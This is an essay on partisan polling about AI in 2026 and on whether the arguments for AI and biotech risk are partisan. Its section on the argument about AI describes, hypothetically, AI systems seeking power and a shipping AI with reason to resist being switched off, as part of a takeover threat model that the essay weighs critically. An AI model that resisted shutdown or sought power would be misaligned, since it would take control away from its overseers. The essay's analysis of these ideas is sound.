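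It is unclear how many votes the issue of data centres changed. In an NBC exit poll, 23% of voters called data centres crucial to their vote for Congress and another 33% called them a major factor. But a voter can call any number of issues a major factor, and when pollsters in Wisconsin asked people to name their top concerns, data centres ranked below the cost of living, immigration and the economy, according to The Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections*.

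In the August survey, 48% of people who opposed local data centres planned to vote for the Democratic House candidate, compared with 25% for the Republican. Opponents were more likely to favour Democrats even after the researchers accounted for party and ideology. Still, some may have decided to vote Democratic first and then picked up their view of data centres from the campaign, in which case a party cue would have influenced Democrats rather than Republicans.

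Votes on data centres themselves gave a clearer result, because people could oppose one without supporting a Democrat. By one count, voters approved 40 of 41 local measures to restrict data centres. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that most Republicans in its exit poll opposed having a data centre in their area but still voted mainly for Republican candidates, despite disagreeing with Trump on this issue.

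Pollsters disagree about whether AI gave Democrats an advantage. Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats*, based on a September survey of 1,074 likely voters, found that they had a significant lead on the issue. In an AP-NORC poll of all adults a few days later, the parties were almost level and the most common answer was to trust neither. Likely voters follow politics more closely than other adults, which may explain part of the difference. A question that makes it easy to choose neither party also tends to shrink any lead. AP-NORC found that 67% of adults disapproved of how Trump was handling AI, which gave Democrats plenty of people to win over, but many of them did not trust Democrats either.

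Democrats are starting to mention the danger of AI together with the behaviour of its owners. In his victory speech, Senator Jon Ossoff of Georgia said that technology tycoons were building bunkers while warning that their creations could wipe out humanity. A Republican who hears about extinction mainly in speeches like this might see the warning as an attack on Trump's allies. In the Zika experiment, a similar association made one side less worried about the virus, although everyone had read the same facts.

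## How far can a reported party gap be trusted?

Two pollsters asked Americans in 2026 whether AI was moving too fast. YouGov found a party gap of 5 points in late spring, and AP-NORC found one of 22 points in September. Chance, different methods and a real change in opinion could each explain some of the difference. Chance is the easiest to measure, and it affects party gaps more than national figures.

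### The margin of error on a gap

A pollster can, by bad luck, reach a batch of Democrats who are more worried than most. The standard error measures how far luck of this kind typically moves a result away from the truth. For a party gap, it is:

√( D × [ p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂ ] )

Here p₁ is the share of Democrats who give a particular answer, n₁ is the number of Democrats in the survey, and p₂ and n₂ are the same for Republicans. D is the design effect, the factor by which weighting and sampling design increase the variance of a survey estimate. Pollsters weight their data because some groups are hard to reach. If a survey has too few young men, each one counts as more than one person, so the result depends more on those few people's answers.

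The margin of error is 1.96 times the standard error. If a pollster ran the same survey many times, about 95% of the results would fall within that margin of the true value.

The Annenberg Public Policy Center interviewed 643 Democrats and 515 Republicans in its summer survey, and gives a design effect of 1.67 for the whole sample. Suppose it was the same in both parties. On regulation, 80% of Democrats and 58% of Republicans said the government had done too little, so the calculation is:

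1. For Democrats, 0.80 × 0.20 ÷ 643 = 0.00025.
2. For Republicans, 0.58 × 0.42 ÷ 515 = 0.00047.
3. The sum is 0.00072, and multiplying it by 1.67 gives 0.0012.
4. The square root of 0.0012 is 0.035, or 3.5 points, which makes the margin of error about 7 points.

The true gap is therefore probably between 15 and 29 points. Its exact size is uncertain, but it is very unlikely to be nil.

In the same survey, 41% of Democrats and 36% of Republicans expected AI to have a negative impact on the country. The same calculation gives a standard error of 3.7 points and a margin of about 7 again. The gap here is only 5 points, so the true figure could be anywhere from 12 points higher among Democrats to 2 points higher among Republicans.

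Readers can easily underestimate the uncertainty in a party gap, because the 3.5-point margin of error that Annenberg prints is for the whole sample. The margin on the gap is twice as large because each party makes up about half of the sample or less, and both percentages can be wrong. Rounding the two percentages to whole numbers can also put the gap off by up to a point.

A gap that could be zero in one survey may still be real, and other evidence suggests that this one is. In a February survey for Pew, Gottfried and colleagues found that 43% of Democrats and 37% of Republicans expected AI's impact on society over the next 20 years to be negative. That gap is only a point larger than Annenberg's, but Pew interviewed about four times as many people, so its margin of error is about 3 points and the gap is probably not due to chance.

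Annenberg also asked about AI's impact on 13 areas, from medical research to children's safety, some in the spring and some in the summer. Democrats were more negative than Republicans about all 13. Three of the gaps (on medical research, mental health and competition with China) are within their margins of error, if the design effect was about the same in the spring. But if the parties had the same expectations, it would be odd for all 13 gaps to run in the same direction by chance. The results are not independent, though, since many of the same people answered all 13 questions.

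The formula accounts only for random sampling error, not for people who refuse to take part. Pew's cumulative response rate, which counts refusals at every stage from the first invitation, was 3%. Pew weights its sample to match the population on age, education, party, past vote and much else, which corrects for many but not all of the differences between people who answer and people who don't. If the Republicans who most distrust institutions refuse surveys, and they are also more worried about AI, pollsters will understate Republican worry and overstate the gap.

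### Why did two polls on AI's pace differ by 17 points?

Throughout 2026, pollsters reported similar shares of all Americans who thought AI was moving too fast, but their figures for the other answers differed much more.

| Poll in 2026 | Too fast | About right | Too slow | None of these |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News, January (registered voters) | about 60% | about 30% | 6% | about 4% |
| Pew, February | 63% | 19% | 2% | 16% |
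| YouGov, May 29–June 1 | 65% | 22% | 1% | about 12% |
| AP-NORC, September | 64% | 27% | 8% | about 1% |

Fox News' *Too Fast, Too Unchecked?* (2026) reports that in January, Democrats were more likely than Republicans to say AI was advancing "too quickly". For February, Gottfried and colleagues break the answers down by sex, age and race instead of party. The best comparison by party is therefore between YouGov, which found that 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans said the same, and AP-NORC, which found 76% and 54%.

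Chance alone is unlikely to explain the difference between the two gaps. If each gap has a margin of about 7 points, as in Annenberg's survey, the difference between them has a margin of about 10 (the square root of 7² + 7²), and the actual difference is 17. However, YouGov had asked a similar question three weeks earlier and found a gap of 9 points. Measured from that gap, the difference is 13 points, which is closer to what chance could produce.

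The answer options probably matter too. Pew offered "not sure" and 16% of people chose it, while nearly everyone in AP-NORC's poll chose one of the three main answers, so people with no firm view may have picked a side. But too few people were undecided in YouGov's poll to explain AP-NORC's gap. Only 9% of YouGov's Democrats said neither "too quickly" nor "about the right pace". Even if all of them had switched to "too quickly" and no Republican had, YouGov's gap would have been 14 points.

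The polls' treatment of leaners, people who call themselves independents but lean toward a party, can't easily explain the difference either. YouGov found that 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans thought AI was moving too fast, compared with AP-NORC's 76% and 54%. YouGov reports independents as a separate group, which may include leaners, while AP-NORC may have counted leaners with the parties. If so, and if leaners are as common as in Pew's February survey, about 82% of Democratic leaners and 35% of Republican leaners would have to think AI was moving too fast to account for the difference. That would put the two groups 47 points apart, although leaners usually resemble the other supporters of their party.

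The two polls also recruit people differently. AP-NORC uses a panel that NORC recruits by random selection, while YouGov invites anyone to join its panel and pays members to take part. That difference seems to affect results for young people. In YouGov's poll, 50% of adults under 30 opposed a data centre in their community, compared with 62% of older people. In Annenberg's survey that summer, the youngest group was the most opposed, at 70%. But the party gaps in opposition to data centres were similar, at 12 points in YouGov's poll and 15 in Annenberg's, so YouGov's methods don't seem to hide party gaps in general.

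The wording of the questions may have widened the gap between the parties. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) describes the AP-NORC question as being about AI technology "in the U.S.", and Fox News asked about the use of AI in the United States. These two polls had the most people saying "too slow". Mentioning the country may remind people of the race with China, which Republicans care more about winning. These polls may also have had more "too slow" answers only because few people said they were unsure. A pollster could test the effect of the wording by mentioning the United States to a random half of the sample.

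Two Fox News polls show how much difference wording can make. In December 2025, eight in ten voters chose developing AI carefully, to manage the risks, over developing it rapidly, to stay ahead of countries like China. Six weeks later, in January, six in ten said AI use was moving too quickly. Voters under 30 were more cautious than those 65 and over in the first poll but less cautious in the second. Democrats were more cautious than Republicans in both.

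The best evidence of a real change comes from Pew, which has asked its question about concern and excitement every year since 2021 and always counts people who lean toward a party with that party. Pew Research Center's *Democrats are now more worried than Republicans about AI* (2026), published in September, reports that 56% of Democrats and 49% of Republicans were more concerned than excited in June. The gap, measured as the Democratic share minus the Republican share, was −13 points in 2023, −9 in 2024, +1 in 2025 and +7 in 2026. Chance could explain part of any one of these changes, but three in a row in the same direction are hard to dismiss.

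Most of the change in concern came from people with strong political views. Between 2023 and 2026, concern rose from 45% to 63% among liberal Democrats and fell by 14 points among conservative Republicans. It did not change significantly among moderates in either party.

The parties probably moved apart in 2026, but a jump from 5 to 22 points in four months would be much faster than anything in Pew's figures. The summer's AI incidents and the election campaign could have sped up the split after June. If YouGov repeated its question in exactly the same form, it would be easier to tell how much of the jump was real.

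### Party is a poor guide to what a person thinks

Even if AP-NORC's 22-point gap is exactly right, knowing a person's party helps little in predicting their answer. With parties of equal size, answers of 76% and 54% give a correlation of about 0.23 between party and thinking that AI is moving too fast. Squaring that correlation gives the share of the variation in answers that party accounts for, about 5%. Party accounts for about 29% of the variation in belief that humans are causing most of the warming, which 75% of Democrats and 21% of Republicans hold.

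A randomly chosen Democrat and Republican would disagree about the pace of AI 48% of the time. Two randomly chosen Republicans would disagree slightly more often, 50% of the time, because their party is almost evenly split.

A gap of this size can still matter a great deal in politics, because candidates need to win over groups of voters. A policy that appeals to three-quarters of one party and half of the other will be easier to campaign on among the first party's voters.

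On some questions about AI, other characteristics matter more than party. The table compares groups in Annenberg's summer survey.

| Groups compared | Government has done too little to regulate AI | AI will have a negative impact on the country |
|---|---|---|
| Democrats and Republicans | 80% and 58% | 41% and 36% |
| Aged 18–29 and 65 or older | 74% and 70% | 47% and 30% |
| Non-users of AI and heavy users | 71% and 63% | 54% and 29% |

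Party matters most for regulation. But on AI's likely impact, the gap between non-users and heavy users is five times the party gap, and the gap between the youngest and oldest groups is more than three times the party gap. These groups are small, so the margins of error are wide (about 10 points for the usage gap and 11 for the age gap), but both gaps are too large to be due to chance. It isn't clear whether using AI makes people more hopeful about it or hopeful people use it more.

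Pew's larger survey found a similar pattern. Women were 7 points more likely than men to expect a negative impact on society, about the same as the party gap of 6, and people under 30 were 13 points more likely than those 65 and over. Women were also more likely than men to say AI was advancing too quickly, by 68% to 58%. Age made little difference to this view, which 61% to 65% of each age group held.

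### Would people give the same answer twice?

Many people have not thought much about AI and may answer differently on another day. Annenberg asked the same people about AI's impact on the country in the spring and again in the summer. The correlation between the two sets of answers was 0.64, where 1 would mean that everyone kept the same position relative to everyone else.

If the answers followed a bell curve, a correlation of 0.64 would mean that about 28% of people switched between the more optimistic and more pessimistic halves of the country in four months. Some of them may have changed their minds after reading the news, and others may never have had a settled opinion. Two interviews aren't enough to tell these groups apart, but a third would help, because people who had really changed their minds should mostly stick to their new answer.

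The figure isn't especially low for a survey. The correlation was 0.66 for how often people used AI, a fact about their own lives, and 0.55 for their views on local data centres. But the calculation for AI's impact covers only 1,089 of the 1,241 people Annenberg interviewed twice. It presumably leaves out anyone who said they weren't sure in at least one interview, and those people are likely to have the least stable opinions.

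Unstable answers tend to make party gaps look smaller. If a fifth of each party answered a yes-or-no question by tossing a coin, a true gap of 20 points among everyone else would look like one of 16, because the coin-tossers would have no gap between them. The correlation between party and worry may therefore be low partly because of noise. If 36% of the variation in answers about the pace of AI were noise, removing it would raise the correlation from 0.23 to about 0.29. Party would then account for about 8% of the variation instead of 5%, which is still far less than for climate change.

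Interviewing the same people again also makes it easier to detect change, because the result can't be due to the second survey reaching more pessimistic people. When Annenberg treats its two surveys as separate samples, its estimate of the change in expected negative impact has a margin of error of 4.8 points. When it follows the same individuals, the margin falls to 3.7 points.

### Answers given out of loyalty

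Some people answer survey questions to show support for their side rather than to report what they believe, which researchers call expressive answering. Shortly after Donald Trump's first inauguration, the political scientists Brian Schaffner and Samantha Luks showed Americans two unlabelled photographs, one of the crowd at that inauguration and one of the obviously larger crowd at Barack Obama's in 2009, and asked which had more people in it. About 15% of Trump voters chose the picture with fewer people, while hardly any of Hillary Clinton's voters did.

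Paying people for correct answers can discourage them from giving answers just because they favor their party. In *Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics* (2015), John Bullock, Alan Gerber and two colleagues asked Democrats and Republicans factual questions, such as how unemployment had changed under a particular president. Small payments for correct answers cut the party gap by more than half. The gap shrank further when the researchers also paid people for admitting that they didn't know, which suggests that many partisan answers were guesses that favored the respondent's party.

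Paying people for correct answers may still not reveal what they believe, because someone who wants the money may give the answer they expect the researchers to count as correct. Other experiments have also found less expressive answering. Adam Berinsky tried several ways of encouraging honesty about political rumours, including the false claim that Obama was a Muslim, and concluded that most people who endorsed the rumours seemed to believe them.

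Researchers would struggle to pay people for accuracy about AI catastrophe because nobody knows the right answer yet. They could instead pay for accurate forecasts of things they can check within a year or two, such as job losses in a particular trade. If the party gap in those forecasts shrank when money was at stake, some of the gap in worry about AI would probably be expressive as well.

Until somebody does this, there are only hints. A Democrat can criticise Trump more directly when asked whether the government has done enough than when asked about AI's impact on the country, which fits Annenberg's gaps of 22 and 5 points on those questions. But the gap was also 21 points on a question about the environment that didn't mention the government. Pew found that opinion moved mainly among liberals and conservatives, but this is ambiguous too, because people with strong political views are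 likely both to follow party cues sincerely and to enjoy cheering for their side.

Another hint comes from YouGov's poll, which included statements about AI from Pope Leo XIV without naming him. People who disliked the pope agreed with his statements about as often as people who liked him, and 83% of respondents agreed with one, that AI cannot know what love or friendship means. Because respondents didn't see his name, they could not use their answers to show loyalty to the pope or dislike of him. YouGov did not test the same statements with his name attached, so the effect of naming him is unknown.

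### "Bipartisan" and "divided" can describe the same poll

Journalists described AP-NORC's September results as a sign of agreement. The Associated Press story in the Los Angeles Times opens with the claim that worries about AI "cross party lines", although it later reports that about three-quarters of Democrats but only about half of Republicans thought AI was developing too fast. Labow's summary of the same poll reports "bipartisan agreement" on some government priorities and "sharp partisan differences" on others.

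It is uncertain whether most Republicans shared the worry about speed. If Republicans made up about 45% of AP-NORC's sample, as they do in Pew's, the 54% figure has a margin of error of about 4 points. A slightly different sample could have put it at 50%, and the poll would then have shown Republicans evenly split instead of majorities of both parties worried.

Pew's figures have also been reported both as agreement between the parties and as a gap. In November 2025, Tech Brew (2025) called it "a rare consensus" that 51% of one party and 50% of the other were more concerned than excited. The next year the figures were 56% and 49%, and Pew's headline was that Democrats were now more worried. Both descriptions are accurate, but the gap had grown by only 6 points, and about half of each party was still more concerned than excited. Similarly, Gottfried and colleagues describe low confidence in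 the government's ability to regulate AI as common in both parties, while Pew Research Center's chart heading emphasizes that Democrats are now more sceptical.

ScienceBlog's *Most Americans Think AI Will Make Their Lives Worse* is harder to defend. It reports that Democrats, independents and Republicans wanted more AI regulation "in roughly equal measure" and that the party gap "shrinks to almost nothing", but later gives the figures as 77% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans. It also contrasts AI with issues on which the parties are 65 to 76 points apart. Those gaps come from a different question, about whether Kamala Harris would have done better than Trump, and on that question the gap for AI was 65 points.

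"Bipartisan agreement" can refer to a view that most people don't hold. Fox News used the phrase in December 2025 because similar shares of both parties expected AI to widen the income gap, but only 44% of all voters did.

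## Are the arguments for worry themselves partisan?

More Democrats than Republicans now worry about AI, but a Republican could share that worry without giving up many political beliefs. The arguments for worrying about advanced AI and engineered viruses rest mostly on factual claims that people in either party could accept or reject. Political outlook matters much more in arguments about what governments should do.

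### The argument about AI

The usual argument that AI could escape human control goes roughly like this:

1. Companies will probably build AI systems that pursue goals and outperform people at most tasks. (Factual claim)
2. Most goals are easier to achieve with more money, more computing power and less interference, so these systems will tend to seek power. (Factual claim)
3. Developers can't yet reliably remove this tendency before they release a system. (Factual claim)
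4. Very capable systems that seek power could kill everyone or permanently take control away from people. (Factual claim)
5. Preventing this is worth giving up a lot. (Value)
6. Governments should therefore limit or license the most advanced systems. (Remedy claim)

*Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Grace, 2022) gives three reasons to expect AI systems to pursue goals. Systems that pursue goals would be valuable to businesses, training might produce them even if nobody intended it, and a system with some tendency to pursue goals might develop a stronger one. Grace then lists the weaknesses she sees in the argument.

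Philosophers use the term "instrumental convergence" for the idea that very different goals all give a system reason to seek power. An AI system that manages a shipping company, for example, can't maximise profits if somebody switches it off, so it has a reason to prevent that.

The claim that AI systems would tend to seek power, whatever their goals, is one of the most disputed steps in the argument for worry. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that the leading defences of this claim don't establish a version strong enough to support the conclusion. More computing power might be useful to a system without giving it any reason to overthrow humanity. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) takes the worry seriously but concedes that nobody has yet found a satisfactory general way to state the claim mathematically, let alone prove it. This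 dispute doesn't depend on views about taxes or the size of government, so a socialist could agree with Thorstad as easily as a libertarian could.

Politics bears more directly on the claim about developers. Whether they *can* remove a dangerous tendency is a technical question, but people also have to judge whether they *will* take the time to do it. People who think highly of business may expect companies to fix the problem because dangerous products lose money, while those who think less of it may expect companies to release the system anyway because a competitor is about to. Party outlook could therefore affect how likely people think a disaster is, though neither view of business is enough to show how likely it actually is.

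The value premise is less divisive than it may look, because nearly everyone already thinks the death of everybody alive today would be terrible. The argument doesn't need the controversial view, held by some philosophers, that extinction would be especially bad because it would prevent an enormous number of future lives.

### The argument about engineered viruses

The argument about synthetic biology has a similar structure:

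1. Scientists can alter some viruses to make them more dangerous. (Factual claim)
2. Such a virus could escape from a laboratory, or somebody could release it on purpose. (Factual claim)
3. The work is becoming cheaper and easier. (Factual claim)
4. An outbreak could kill millions of people before a vaccine was ready. (Factual claim)
5. Preventing this is worth some money and some delay to research. (Value)
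6. Companies that make DNA to order should have to check what their customers are buying. (Remedy claim)

The factual claims about synthetic biology are less speculative. The SARS virus infected researchers at a Beijing laboratory in 2004 and spread to people outside it. In 2017, Canadian researchers announced that they had rebuilt horsepox, a relative of smallpox, from mail-order DNA for about $100,000. Sceptics reply that growing a dangerous virus still takes hands-on skill that people can't learn from written instructions, so the number of people able to do it may be rising more slowly than the falling cost suggests.

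People can also believe the danger is real for different political reasons. A Republican who distrusts virus laboratories may think an accident is likely, while a Democrat who trusts scientists may worry more about terrorists. Either concern is enough to support the argument.

### Where distrust of regulation comes in

Both arguments end with a remedy, and this is where regulatory scepticism has the most force. A measure is worth its cost *C* if:

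p × r × L > C

Here *p* is the chance of disaster without the measure, *r* is the share of that chance the measure would remove, and *L* is the loss if the disaster happens. The chance and the cost have to cover the same period.

Suppose a licensing law for AI would cost $20 billion and the disaster would cost $10 trillion. The table gives four invented people's views of the law.

| Person | Chance of disaster (p) | Share the law removes (r) | Expected benefit | Supports the law? |
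|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1% | 30% | $30 billion | Yes |
| Ben | 1% | 10% | $10 billion | No |
| Carla | 0.5% | 30% | $15 billion | No |
| Dan | 3% | 10% | $30 billion | Yes |

Ana and Ben think the danger is equally great. They disagree about the law because Ben expects the agency to be slow, or the companies to find a way around the law. Carla also opposes the law, but because she is less worried. A pollster who asked only about the law would put Ben and Carla in the same group. Dan is as sceptical of regulation as Ben, but supports the law because he thinks a disaster is three times as likely.

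Scepticism about regulation can also raise *C*. Someone who thinks a licensing agency would control what people may say or publish will include that in *C*, even though it is hard to put in dollars. But this scepticism is not a reason to lower *p*. Distrust of government can even be a reason to raise *p* if the government is paying for the dangerous research.

As the possible loss grows, doubts about whether a rule works matter less. If *L* were $100 trillion, Ben's expected benefit would be $100 billion, and he should support the law even though he thinks it would remove only a tenth of the danger. *Big bang, low bar* (2023) makes the related point that the greater the possible damage, the less likely a danger has to be before people should take it seriously. For Ana, the law is worth its cost if the chance of disaster is above about 0.7%. With a loss ten times as large, the threshold falls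 to about 0.07%.

This reasoning can justify spending huge sums on dangers that are almost certainly imaginary if the loss is large enough, so somebody still has to give a reason to think that *p* is not vanishingly small. A law could also make things worse, for instance by moving AI development to a country with weaker rules, in which case *r* is negative and a bigger danger is a stronger reason to oppose the law.

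### Can doubt about climate science properly carry over?

A person who thinks climate scientists exaggerate could reasonably distrust warnings about AI too. In both fields, experts predict a disaster on a scale nobody has yet seen, their forecasts depend on assumptions that outsiders struggle to check, and alarming results bring attention and funding. If she believes these conditions led to exaggeration once, she has some reason to expect it again.

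She could add that the evidence about AI is weaker, so if the evidence on climate isn't good enough for her, the evidence on AI shouldn't be either. The climate scientist Zeke Hausfather and three colleagues checked 17 temperature projections published between 1970 and 2007. They found that 14 were consistent with later warming, after adjusting for differences between the assumed and actual emissions and other influences on climate. Nobody can check forecasts of AI catastrophe this way. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) cites a survey in which the median machine-learning researcher gave a 5% chance that human-level AI would lead to an outcome such as human extinction. That figure summarises opinions about something that has never happened.

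One reply is that her starting point is wrong. If most of the old temperature projections were fairly accurate, the history of climate science is a reason to trust experts more. But this will not persuade someone who rejects the comparison, and success in one field is only weak evidence about another.

A better reply is that distrusting a forecast doesn't show the danger is small. If she throws out the 5% estimate, the true chance could be higher or lower. To dismiss the danger, she needs a reason to think it is tiny, such as a flaw in the claim that AI systems would seek power. She can look for that flaw herself, because the argument is a chain of claims rather than the output of a computer model that only specialists can run.

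Her doubts apply even less to laboratory accidents, which have already happened. So doubt about climate science can justify giving less weight to experts' numbers on AI, but it isn't a good reason to ignore the argument.

### Arguments for worry from different political traditions

People with very different politics have argued that AI is dangerous. They often make the same factual claim about losing control of AI but hold different beliefs about what makes it objectionable.

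Bernie Sanders makes a progressive case for worry. In *AI poses unprecedented threats. Congress must act now*, he asks whether leaders would go to war more readily if robots did the fighting and they no longer had to worry about their own soldiers dying. He also reports that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, told him it was only a matter of time before AI became smarter than humans. In a magazine article, Sanders (2026) lists authoritarian government, higher electricity bills and environmental damage alongside the loss of human control. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) quotes him saying that the future can't be left to "a handful of Big Tech oligarchs".

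A conservative could reject everything Sanders believes about oligarchs and still accept what he reports from Hinton, and someone else could do the reverse. An article in Common Dreams, a progressive outlet, grants that the other harms are real but questions why Sanders ranks loss of control above them. It suggests that this fear depends on images from old films, such as the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. Another article in the same outlet replies, in effect, that superintelligence can't be dismissed as science fiction while companies are planning to build it. Those plans are a good reason to think about the danger, although companies' plans sometimes fail.

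On the right, Senator Josh Hawley argues that the American republic rests on the worth and liberty of ordinary people, and that AI threatens both. In a speech to the National Conservatism Conference, published by his Senate office in *ICYMI* (2025), he attacked transhumanism, the belief that people should use technology to overcome the limits of human nature. WORLD's *The right’s looming war over AI* reports that he also made a complaint Sanders could have made, that the AI "revolution" was giving still more power to those who already had the most.

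Geoffrey Miller, a psychology professor, argued in religious terms at the same conference. He called superintelligence a false god and said its developers were trying to fill the place of religion in their own lives. He also warned that it could exterminate humanity. But he had found many people oddly unconcerned about extinction, so he spent most of the talk on what would happen if humanity survived. He thought superintelligence would still ruin work, marriage and faith.

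Those are objections to AI that works as its makers intend, and a person could share them without believing that people will lose control of it. They resemble the moral objections to synthetic biology, which were a poor predictor of who feared a catastrophe.

*Antiqua et Nova*, a Vatican document from January 2025, keeps its religious and factual claims further apart. It draws on scripture to warn against putting something made by humans in God's place. It relies on the concerns of AI researchers to warn that AI weapons could threaten humanity's survival, so an atheist can accept the second warning without the first.

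*Apocalypse insurance and the hardline libertarian take on AI* starts from property rights. Libertarians generally think that a factory owner who fills a neighbour's air with lead dust should pay for the damage. The essay applies the same rule to risk, arguing that an AI company takes something that doesn't belong to it if it keeps the profits when things go well and everyone else dies when they don't.

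Ordinary liability insurance can't solve this, because nobody would be left to collect. The essay therefore says companies should pay people in advance for the risk. Suppose each of 340 million Americans would want $10,000 to accept an extra 0.1% chance of dying. A company would owe them $3.4 trillion, which would give it a strong reason to make its system safer or not build it.

This argument doesn't depend on trusting regulators. The essay treats a government-enforced shutdown as a last resort that is unlikely to work well. Libertarians could still object that someone has to decide how large the risk is, and that whoever does would be a lot like a regulator, but that would be an objection to the remedy rather than to the argument for worry.

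### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

Dismissals of AI risk also come from different political directions. A common complaint on the left is that talk of extinction distracts from harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions and lost jobs. People with no obvious party loyalty make this complaint too. Richards, Agüera y Arcas and Lajoie, in *The Illusion Of AI’s Existential Risk*, argue that thinking about extinction may prevent people from addressing the dangers AI poses to society today. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?* (2025) accepts that extreme risks are possible but says that researchers with limited resources should deal with more urgent harms first.

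This is mostly a claim about the effects of discussing a danger, so it can't show that the danger isn't real. In 2023, a *Nature* editorial urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" when AI poses risks today. *Big bang, low bar* treats the editorial as an example of how easily people forget that very large dangers deserve attention even when unlikely.

The complaint may also be wrong about the effects of warning about extinction. Some critics say that such talk creates hype, which draws investment into AI and attention away from its harms. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) suggests a simpler explanation, that ChatGPT caused both the investment and the fear. It concedes that warnings could distract people if they concerned only imaginary future systems and explicitly played down current harms.

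Hoes and Gilardi tested the complaint in three online experiments in 2024, with a total of 10,800 participants. All participants in the first and third experiments were American, and half of those in the second were British. Some people read five news headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read no headlines. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that what the groups read would differ mainly in content.

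The table shows how much the headlines about existential risk changed people's ratings.

| What people rated | February | May | June |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28 | not asked | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18 | not asked | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1 to 10) | not asked | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm (1 to 10) | not asked | −0.42 | +0.11 |

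If extinction talk distracted people from immediate harms, their ratings of those harms should have fallen. Only one rating fell, that of the harms' impact in May, and the drop narrowly missed statistical significance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the many hypotheses they tested. The drop didn't recur in June, when the sample was larger. The June result, with a margin of error of about 0.3 points, is hard to reconcile with a fall of more than about 0.2 points on the ten-point scale.

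In a University of Zurich press release, Gilardi said that public discussion "shouldn't be 'either-or'". That seems right for individual readers. But the experiments measured opinions once, after people had read a few headlines, and many critics worry more about institutions. A research funder with a fixed budget, for example, has to choose between projects. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the results leave open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

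### Who benefits from the warnings?

Other critics argue that warnings about extinction serve somebody's interests. An article in Undark, a science magazine, asks why the people who build and profit from AI are among those leading the warnings. One reason it gives is that talking about a hypothetical threat costs them far less than fixing the harm they are doing now.

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen made a similar charge from the other direction in his 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*. He compared campaigners against AI risk to the "Baptists and bootleggers" of Prohibition. The Baptists sincerely believed alcohol was harmful, and the bootleggers made money from the ban. In his view, the bootleggers of AI are executives who want regulation because it would protect them from smaller competitors.

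Peter Thiel, another investor on the right, worries more about the state. In a 2025 interview with the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat, he warned that constant talk of existential risk could help bring about an oppressive world government.

Someone's interests are a good reason to give less weight to what they say. If the only evidence for AI risk were that chief executives said they were frightened, these objections would be serious. But an argument that anyone can check doesn't become worse because a rich person repeats it. The same suspicion applies to people who dismiss the danger. Andreessen invests in AI companies, and Agüera y Arcas, who co-wrote the article calling existential risk an illusion, is a vice president at Google.

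Andreessen's and Thiel's objections are more convincing when applied to remedies. A licensing law that shut out small companies would do a lot of harm, and a world government with the power to stop AI research might do an enormous amount. These harms are reasons to use a larger value for *C*, but they aren't evidence that AI is safe.

### Does a party gap discredit a belief?

A belief can follow party lines and still be true. Democrats and Republicans disagree about whether humans are causing most global warming, and one side has to be right.

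A party gap can still be a reason to give less weight to the number of people who hold a belief. If ten million people believed AI was dangerous because they had all copied the same senator, their agreement would be about as much evidence as the senator's opinion alone. It would be much stronger evidence if each of them had thought carefully about AI. This applies equally to people who are calm because their party is.

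Pew's figures give both parties some reason to doubt themselves. Between 2023 and 2026, the share more concerned than excited about AI rose by 10 points among Democrats and fell by 10 among Republicans. Both had lived through the same developments, so news about the technology can't easily explain why they moved in opposite directions. Some of the change may still be reasonable, if it reflects how much each side trusts the new president to handle AI.

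The philosopher Hrishikesh Joshi has made a more general argument for doubt. Partisans tend to agree with their party about many subjects that have no logical connection, such as abortion, gun control and climate change. For all of these opinions to be correct, their party would have to be right every time the two sides disagreed. Joshi thinks this is unlikely, and that partisans should therefore be less confident in these opinions as a group. They might answer that their side is better at something that matters to all of these subjects, such as listening to experts, but they would need evidence of that from outside their party.

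For now, this argument is weaker for AI than for climate change, because party accounts for only about 5% of the variation in whether people think AI is moving too fast. A Democrat who worries about AI agrees with many Republicans and disagrees with many Democrats, so she is unlikely to have adopted that worry just as part of her party's set of views.
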